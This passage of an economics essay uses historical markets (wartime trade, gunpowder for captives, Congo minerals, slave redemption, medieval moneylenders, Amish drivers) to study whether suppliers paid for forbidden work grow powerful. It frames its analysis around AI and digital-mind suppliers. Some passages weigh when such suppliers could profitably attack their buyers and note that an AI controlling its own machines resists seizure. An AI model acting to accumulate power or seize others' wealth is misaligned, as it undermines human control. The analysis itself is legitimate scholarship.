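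Some countries keep trading with their enemies during a war. In *Sleeping with the Enemy*, Barbieri and Levy (1999) tested statistically whether the level or trend of trade changed when war began, using seven pairs of opponents since 1870. In most cases war had no significant effect on trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary fall. This counts against the theory that states forgo trade to limit a rival's gains, because an enemy's relative gains should matter most in wartime.

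Grinberg's book *Trade in War* argues that whether a state trades with its enemy depends on the product. A state has good reason to ban trade in a product if the enemy can quickly turn the gains into military strength and the ban would cost the state little revenue. If the war will end before the enemy can use the gains, trade does no harm on the battlefield. If a ban would permanently damage an important source of revenue, the state may keep trading despite the immediate danger.

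Constrained agents who care about the distant future face a longer competition, so even a supplier that needs twenty years to turn its markup into more machines can do so before it ends. Grinberg's reasoning would then favour a boycott only if the forbidden work were of little value to the buyers.

### Taxing trade with a possible enemy

Governments have long restricted trade in "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. In 1076 the Song court in China banned exports of saltpetre and sulphur, two ingredients of gunpowder, to neighbouring states. The two uses are harder to separate in modern cases, because computer-controlled machine tools can make parts for both missiles and golf clubs. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) reports that the European Union's customs list of dual-use goods has doubled in scope over the past two decades.

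Alekseev and Lin also worked out how heavily a government should tax exports of these goods. In their illustration, of every dollar that China spends on American chips, about 20 cents goes towards its military. But about 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics that contain the chips, so an export tax also raises prices for American buyers. In simplified form, the security part of the best tax is

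(ω × military part − returning part) / ε

Here ω is the importance of winning a conflict relative to consumption, and ε measures how easily the other country can find substitutes. If ω is 1 and ε is 2, the best tax is 5 percent. Doubling ω raises it to 15 percent. If ω stays at 2 but China can replace American chips more easily, so that ε is 5, the best tax falls to 6 percent. A government that can only allow or ban exports may choose a ban if the best tax is high enough.

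ω can play a very large part. Alekseev and Lin applied their model to a possible war between the United States and China and inferred from military spending that the American government values winning at 2.5 times US annual GDP. This estimate depends heavily on how many weapons each side already has.

Constrained agents import work from their rivals and pay with money. Suppliers can spend that money on anything, so buyers can't tax only the part that pays for growth. The nearest equivalent in Alekseev and Lin's scenarios is an import tariff, which the United States can use to shrink China's budget. The tax on purchases discussed earlier would similarly reduce what suppliers of forbidden work earn.

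In these scenarios, China's export policy has more effect than America's, but American policy has much more effect than China's if every country in the Western coalition joins in. Shipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. Similarly, a boycott of forbidden work would accomplish less if some constrained agents bought the results and resold them to the rest.

Subsidies to a country's own industry had five times the effect of trade policy, because countries make most of their military equipment at home. Whether constrained agents should also concentrate on their own growth depends on how much of their suppliers' growth they pay for. In the earlier growth model, with a 2 percent surplus and a 1 percent markup, payments from a constrained group with half of all wealth make up a third of suppliers' gains from the act. If the group has 90 percent of wealth, its payments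 make up 82 percent of those gains, so a large majority can slow its suppliers much more by refusing to buy.

### Trade as a reason for peace

The opposing argument is that trade gives rivals a reason to avoid war. In Seitz and colleagues' model, war makes trade between the two sides more expensive, so countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight. They can then cut their military spending, which lets other countries cut theirs.

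Seitz and colleagues estimated the size of these effects from data on trade, conflicts and military spending, mainly for 1993 to 2001. If lower trade costs led South Korea to export one dollar more to North Korea, the North would gain about 17 cents and the South 6 cents. The whole world would gain 74 cents, including 27 for the United States and 12 for Japan. Most of the benefit would therefore go to countries that took no part in the trade. Seitz and colleagues assume that war disrupts trade, but Barbieri and Levy's results suggest that it often doesn't.

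Suppliers without scruples might be deterred in the same way. Suppose they have 10 units of wealth and could try to seize the buyers' 90, but would lose everything if they failed. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, an attack would pay if its chance of success was above 10 percent. Now suppose they also earn a markup of 2 a year, which is worth 40 today if they discount the future at 5 percent. An attack would end this income whether or not it succeeded, so it would pay only if its chance of success was above 50 percent. If they discounted the future at 10 percent, the income would be worth 20 and the chance would only have to be above 30 percent.

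This deterrent is strongest for suppliers who gain only by selling, because those who also perform the act for themselves would keep part of their income if they broke with their customers. Patience can also make war more attractive. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, point out that a war can lock in the winner's gains and end the need to arm, whereas a peaceful settlement allows trade but leaves both sides to renegotiate under the threat of war.

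Differences between the two sides weaken the case further. *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (Hegre, 2004) found that trade's pacifying effect is clearest between countries of similar size. In the model in *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017), trade reduces arming on both sides if they start with a similar mix of resources, but otherwise it can lead one of them to arm more. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) showed that when rivals dispute resources such as land or oil, free trade can raise the cost of arming by more than the gains from trade, and that the rivals may trade anyway, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trade works best as a source of peace between equal and similar partners, and a constrained majority differs greatly from a few specialised suppliers in both respects.

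Stopping an established trade can still be more dangerous than never starting it. Between 1937 and 1940, Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, two thirds of it from the United States. The American government tried to use this dependence to restrain Japan by tightening sanctions in stages. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after losing American oil. Boycotting suppliers who depend on their customers could carry a similar risk, especially if the suppliers expected to grow weaker by waiting.

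The markup would keep compounding even under a lasting peace. Peace could also help the suppliers more than the buyers, because in the model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin the smaller country spends a larger fraction of its income on arms. If buyers could safely cut their military spending by 1 percent of their wealth a year and suppliers by 3 percent, and both invested the savings, the suppliers would gain share faster than before.

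## Markets in which buyers paid others for the act

In five markets, buyers paid outsiders for something they would not or could not do themselves. Constrained agents have more in common with these buyers than with states that trade with a rival, because those states could usually make what they import, though at a higher cost. In three of the markets, the suppliers captured people or fought over mines, and the income seems to have strengthened at least some of them. In the other two, medieval moneylending and paid car rides for Amish families, the suppliers did not take over.

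Nobody seems to have measured the wealth of both sides in any of the five markets, so a constrained share can't be calculated. The studies count captives, battles or people instead.

### Gunpowder and the Atlantic slave trade

European slave traders bought most of their captives from African rulers, merchants and raiders, and paid in goods such as cloth, iron bars, rum and cowrie shells. From the late 17th century they also paid in weapons. The Royal African Company, an English trading company, shipped about 2,600 firearms a year to Africa in the early 1680s. The historian Joseph Inikori estimates that British ships were carrying 150,000 to 200,000 a year by the end of the 18th century.

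These buyers had no moral objection to enslaving people, whom they transported and sold for profit. The case can therefore show only whether paying a supplier increases its capacity to perform the act.

Historians agree that imports of guns and exports of captives grew together, but they disagree on why. John Thornton argued that African states wanted guns for the larger armies they were building for their own reasons, and that European weapons did not provoke more war. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the opposite view using yearly British figures from 1699 to 1807 on the number of captives bought, the value of the goods exchanged for them, and the value of the gunpowder shipped.

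If gunpowder was only a means of payment, exports of captives should rise in the same year as a large shipment, but if it also helped raiders, exports should rise later, because raids and the march to the coast take time. Whatley estimated the long-run relationship between the three series, then examined what happened after gunpowder exceeded its expected level. For each 1 percent above that level, exports of captives rose by about 0.15 percent the next year.

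That estimate gives more weight to gunpowder in years when British ships dominated their main ports, because raiders could also use British powder to capture people for French or Portuguese ships. It falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Without the weighting, the estimate is 0.12 and could easily be due to chance.

When exports of captives rose, British traders in turn sent more gunpowder for another two or three years. Whatley calls this two-way influence a gun-slave cycle. In simple regressions, the estimated total effect of 1 percent more gunpowder was 0.36 to 0.40 percent more captives over five years. (The paper gives the full model's figure as 50 percent but describes it as similar in size, so it presumably means 0.5 percent.) If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling the gunpowder would have increased exports of captives by roughly 30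 to 40 percent.

Whatley repeated the test with 17 other kinds of goods in place of gunpowder. Most showed no such effect, but four did. One was wrought iron, which may have included guns, and the others were glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a class of textiles. Chance alone would produce only about one false result in 17 tests, so part of gunpowder's apparent effect may come from trade in general.

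Whatley also used the ends of Britain's wars as a test. The government bought most of the country's gunpowder, so when a war ended, the makers had idle mills and could supply Africa cheaply. Whatley found that each 1 percent increase in gunpowder shipped because of this surplus raised slave exports a year later by 0.18 to 0.19 percent. The surplus came from European wars, so African demand can't explain it. But peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, which could have increased purchases even if the gunpowder didn't help anyone capture people.

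The form of payment probably mattered. Guns and gunpowder made up about a fifth of the value of British cargoes by the end of the century, and raiders could use them in raids as soon as they arrived, unlike cloth or rum. A supplier paid in money has to find and buy equipment first, which gives others a chance to refuse to sell it.

Weapons also put pressure on neighbours who did not sell captives. The economic historians Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described an arms race in which a state could hardly defend itself without firearms, and captives were the only thing in great demand that it could trade for them. Some societies that would otherwise have stayed out of the trade may have joined it for protection. This is the conversion under threat described earlier. It reduced the number of agents who refused to perform the act, even though the original buyers never dealt with them.

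On the Gold Coast, Asante won its independence from Denkyira in 1701 after gaining access to firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1750 it claimed most of what is now Ghana, and it prohibited the sale of weapons to its northern territories. A Dutch official on the same coast wrote in 1730 that the steadily increasing prices Europeans paid for prisoners of war encouraged African rulers to fight again. Asante's rise fits Whatley's account, but Whatley notes that British traders did not dominate this region, so the statistics mostly reflect events elsewhere.

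### What armed groups do with income from mines

Whatley could observe only what suppliers bought and how many captives they later sold, but research on African mines follows the suppliers themselves. Manufacturers around the world buy the mines' output, usually through traders and smelters. Most of the money goes to ordinary miners and mining companies, but armed groups take part of it by taxing miners, extorting companies or seizing mines.

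In *This Mine is Mine!* (2017), Berman, Couttenier and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded violent events and mines of 14 minerals in each from 1997 to 2010. When the world price of a mineral rose by a typical amount, the yearly chance of violence in a square that produced it rose from 16.9 percent to 22.5 percent. Price increases in those years may explain 14 to 24 percent of the average violence across African countries.

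A higher price gives armed groups more money, but it also gives them more to fight over. To separate these effects, Berman and colleagues examined what rebel groups did after winning territory. If the territory contained a mine, the group's chance of starting to fight in any given square elsewhere rose by 4 percentage points the next year. Winning territory without a mine had no clear effect. The average group could operate in 335 squares, so a captured mine led to about 13 additional outbreaks of violence, compared with the four or so events a year in which a group was usually involved.

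Berman and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and it rests on only 54 events. A group might capture mines because it is already growing stronger. But when a battle in a mining area didn't change who held the territory, the effect was only a fifth as large, which suggests that holding the mine mattered.

The mine's ownership also mattered. Price increases led to more violence around foreign-owned mines, especially those whose owners came from countries with no colonial ties to the host country. Such companies may have less government protection or be more willing to pay rebels. The campaign group Global Witness accused one foreign company of giving militias in the Democratic Republic of Congo money, rations and AK-47 rifles for access to a gold-bearing river. Prices had less effect on violence where more companies belonged to an industry association that promotes responsible conduct.

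This is better evidence of reinvestment than the gunpowder figures because it shows the same groups becoming more active over a wider area after their income rose, although it measures their growth only by their violence.

### When manufacturers stopped buying from Congo

In July 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to investigate and report whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold has financed armed groups in or near Congo. Campaigners hoped this would cut off the groups' income.

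The law did not forbid buying these minerals. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) explains that many companies stopped buying from the region because they risked bad publicity and because tracing a supply chain was expensive and uncertain. In 2011, two industry coalitions that included Apple, Microsoft and Nokia announced that they no longer bought from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals had no links to the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had taken up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin withdrew. The companies may have acted partly on their own scruples, but they were mostly responding to other people's moral objections.

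The boycott cost participating buyers little, because Congo produced only a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and about 15 percent of its coltan, the ore of tantalum. Chinese buyers, who were not subject to the law, kept buying, at a very large discount. Bargaining theory predicts such a discount when a buyer ignores a boycott and suppliers have few other customers.

Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell steeply. Satellite images support the reported drop, since deforestation slowed around mines for these metals but not around gold mines. Smugglers could still carry gold across the border because it is so valuable for its weight.

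Four statistical studies compared violence before and after the law, and between areas it affected more and less. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, covered the first two years. Stoop and colleagues added three years and used a map with more than three times as many mines. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, extended the period to 2022. They also discuss a study by Baik and others (2024), which covered the period up to 2019.

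| Study | Data until | Areas with gold mines | Areas with tin, tantalum or tungsten mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2012 | More battles | Battles shifted away towards gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2015 | Battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% | Weak evidence of less looting |
| Baik and others | 2019 | More violence | Less violence |
| Rockmore and colleagues | 2022 | Chance of any violence up 69%, chance of a battle up 102% | No consistent effect |

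The percentages apply to affected areas with an average number of gold mines. Parker and Vadheim also found that looting of civilians more than doubled across the affected areas.

The explanation uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit", who treats people less badly because he expects to keep taxing them. Suppose an armed group can take 10 a year from a mine, or loot the miners once for 30 and lose all later income. If the group discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the yearly income is worth 100 today, so the group leaves the miners enough to keep working. If a boycott cuts the income to 2 a year, that income is worth only 20, less than the 30 from looting. The group can also leave to fight for a gold mine. Some groups turned to charcoal, cannabis or palm oil.

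Baik and others reached a more favourable result for tin, tantalum and tungsten areas. Rockmore and colleagues object that Baik's team treated 2014, when companies had to file their first reports, as the start of the policy. Buyers had begun to withdraw years earlier, so the study compared two periods that the law had already affected.

The other studies have weaknesses too. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, so the ban's early effects are hard to separate from those of the American law. Every part of eastern Congo was affected to some degree, and if armed groups carried the fighting into the comparison areas, the studies understate the increase. A new source also improved the reporting of violence after 2017, but Rockmore and colleagues got similar results when they left out the events that only this source recorded.

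A 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited in RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), concluded that peace and security had not improved, despite hopes that they would.

An armed group may loot because it has become poorer, so more violence does not necessarily mean that the suppliers gained wealth or power. None of these four studies measured the groups' income, and the boycott could have slowed their growth while making them more dangerous to the people around them. Miners also lost income, in a country where up to 16 percent of the population depends on small-scale mining.

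Boycotts of other suppliers need not end this way. Congo's armed groups had few moral constraints of any kind, so they could replace the lost income by robbing people. An agent that differs from its customers only in being willing to erase minds would look for honest work instead.

### Paying for captives' freedom in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war in the 1990s, militias captured people in raids on the south, and foreign charities paid for the release of some of them. The charities' only motive was to reduce slavery, but critics feared that the payments would encourage more raids.

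*Buying Freedom* (Appiah and Bunzl, 2007) collects essays on buying slaves in order to free them, including one in which the economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analyse the practice using supply and demand. Charities compete with slave owners to buy captives, so a large enough programme raises the price. The benefit is that some owners then buy fewer people, but the higher price also gives captors a reason to take more.

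The balance between the two effects depends on how easily captors can take more people. In an example from Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best*, part of an economics textbook, owners at first buy 1,000 people at $15 each. Charities then free 800 people. If captors can't increase the supply at all, the price rises to $50 and owners buy only 200. The table adds two other cases, assuming that owners' demand falls in a straight line between those two prices.

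| Captors' response to a higher price | Final price | Additional people captured | People owners still buy | Captors' additional profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 0 | 200 | $35,000 |
| As strong as the owners' | $32.50 | 400 | 600 | $21,000 |
| Unlimited supply at $15 | $15 | 800 | 1,000 | $0 |

In this framework, buying one person's freedom leads to at most one additional capture. At worst, the number of people in slavery stays the same, though the raids to replace those freed do terrible harm to others.

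The last column shows a conflict between reducing captures and limiting the captors' growth. The purchases do the most good for captives when supply is fixed, but they also pay captors the most. When supply is unlimited, captors sell at cost and make no additional profit, but a new captive replaces each one the charities free.

The two aims are harder to separate over several years. Karlan and Krueger's framework treats the captors' capacity as given. If captors spent the additional $35,000 on horses and guns, as Whatley's evidence suggests they might, they could capture more people the next year at any given price, and the limit of one additional capture for each person freed would no longer hold.

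*Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* questions another assumption, that buyers and sellers find each other at once. If they have to search, a redemption programme doesn't necessarily raise the price. Even at the same price, it can increase the number of people captured, because captors find buyers sooner. It can still slow the flow of people into slavery, because charities free some captives before an owner can buy them.

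These theoretical results can't establish what happened in Sudan. That would require reliable data on raids and prices with and without the charities, which are hard to collect in a war. A stable price wouldn't show that the charities had no effect on captures, since in both models captures can rise without any change in price.

### Lenders and rulers in medieval Europe

The medieval Church forbade Christians to lend at interest. Jewish law forbade Jews to charge each other interest but let them charge outsiders, so Christians who needed credit could borrow from Jewish lenders. Lending at interest was a useful service, not a wrong, and the people who provided it were robbed and expelled. The case is relevant only because one group's rule against an activity made that group a customer of another.

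The lenders could not keep their profits. They might otherwise have gained share, because they were a tiny minority serving a very large majority and the ban kept out competitors. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) explains that the English king set up a special institution, the Exchequer of the Jewry, to extract the profits. It lasted for almost a century before it collapsed in the later 13th century, and the expulsion of England's Jews followed in 1290.

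Suppose a loan costs a Jewish lender 10 to provide and earns 30 in interest, and the king takes 15 of the 20 markup. The borrower is 20 poorer than if the loan had been made at cost, but the lender keeps only 5. The king belonged to the Christian majority, so most of the markup returned to the group that had paid it, though not to the borrowers. Borrowers saw the lender collect the interest and may have blamed the lender for money that went to the crown.

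Like a stationary bandit, the king had reason to protect the lenders while he expected a steady income from them, and less reason once heavy taxation had ruined them or he wanted money at once. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) recounts how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July 1306, on the king's orders. The lenders' wealth made them a target but gave them no power to resist.

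Christian lenders could be vulnerable too. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin, 2015) describes how kings, bishops and local rulers across western Europe repeatedly expelled foreigners who lent at interest, most of them Christians from northern Italy. From 1274, Church law required such expulsions. So many Christians were willing to lend at interest that the ban on usury clearly was not a strict constraint for everyone, and some who obeyed it were probably more afraid of punishment than of sinning.

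*Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) uses records from German cities over about six centuries to study what happened when part of the majority dropped the ban on moneylending. After the Reformation, Protestants could enter moneylending and compete with Jewish lenders. Persecution of Jews then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, particularly in cities where Jews had already worked as moneylenders. This suggests that the majority's need for loans had given Jewish lenders some protection. The Reformation could have affected attitudes toward Jews in other ways, but it is harder to see why those would matter most in cities with established Jewish lenders.

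Suppliers in the hypothetical economy would be in the most danger if their customers found a permitted substitute or abandoned the constraint. The suppliers might foresee this and spend part of their markup on defence. The medieval lenders had little chance to do so, because they depended on the ruler to protect them and to enforce their contracts.

### Amish passengers and their drivers

The Amish are a Christian community in North America whose churches forbid members to own or drive cars. They worry that cars would scatter families and congregations, which now live within a buggy ride of each other. But most churches let members ride in cars, so families hire non-Amish neighbours to drive them to hospitals, distant relatives or building sites.

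The Amish sincerely hold their rule against driving, and members who break it may face church discipline. But the Amish don't generally think it wrong for an outsider to drive. They resemble agents who follow a rule about their own conduct but don't want to reduce how often others perform the act.

Hiring drivers has not stopped the Amish population from growing. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated it at about 178,000 in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2024. That is growth of about 3.4 percent a year, compared with less than 1 percent for the United States.

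Nearly all of the growth in the Amish population comes from having many children and keeping most of them in the community. If a couple has six children and 85 percent of them stay, about five adults replace every two. With 28 years to a generation, the population grows by about 3.3 percent a year. If only a third of the children stayed, it would not grow, so whether children stay affects Amish growth far more than anything the Amish pay their drivers.

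Outsourcing is also harmless to their share because they are so few. They are roughly 0.1 percent of the American population. If they hold a similar fraction of its wealth, they gain share from any trade in which they keep more than about 0.1 percent of the surplus. Almost any fare a passenger would accept leaves them more than that. The drivers are not a separate group that could use its earnings to grow. Many people own a car, so competition probably keeps the markup low, and a driver who earns a little more has no reason to have more children.

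The Amish case therefore shows that a constrained group can depend on outsiders for generations without dwindling. It can't show what would happen to a group with 90 percent of all wealth, and it doesn't show whether the Amish share of wealth has kept up with their share of the population. It may not have, because large families divide their land and savings among many heirs.

### Why some suppliers grew and others did not

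The table compares the five markets. Few of the studies recorded prices or profits, so some entries are inferences from the nature of the market.

| Market | Price | What became of suppliers' income | Suppliers' political power | Role of births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captives for Atlantic ships | Rose in the early 18th century | Partly weapons | Some ruled states with armies | None known |
| Congolese minerals | Fell steeply for buyers who ignored the boycott | Fighting over a wider area | Armed groups outside government control | Groups grew by recruiting |
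| Freedom for captives in Sudan | Depends on how easily captors can take more people | Unknown | Armed militias | None known |
| Medieval loans | Well above cost because of the ban | Rulers took much of it | Very little | Unknown |
| Amish car journeys | Probably near cost | Mostly household spending | Same laws as their customers | Buyers have many more children |

High prices alone did not make suppliers powerful. Medieval lenders charged prices that included a monopoly profit, but they couldn't keep it. In the earlier growth model with a markup of 1 percent, the buyers' share falls from 90 percent to 50 percent in 59 years. If an authority took three quarters of the markup and returned it to the buyers, the same fall would take about 235 years.

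Whether suppliers could reinvest depended largely on whether others could seize their income. African rulers who sold captives had armies, and the weapons they received made them harder to rob. Rebel groups in Congo could move to another mine or another business. The medieval lenders had to stay where a king would enforce their contracts, and the same king could seize everything they owned. An AI supplier might be hard to rob if it controlled its own machines, but as exposed as the lenders if it rented them from its customers.

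There are far too few cases to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways. None combines a strict moral rule against the act, a large majority who hold it, and suppliers who are free to keep their profits and expand, which is the combination that matters most here. The Atlantic traders and most mineral buyers paid suppliers who were free to expand, but they had no strict moral rule. Medieval Christians had a rule and a large majority, but their rulers took the suppliers' profits. The Amish have a rule and suppliers who may keep what they earn, but they are a tiny minority.

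Among these cases, the Amish were the only constrained group protected by a high birth rate, and this may not work for digital minds. Amish families can raise six children without being richer than their neighbours, but a digital mind needs hardware for every copy.
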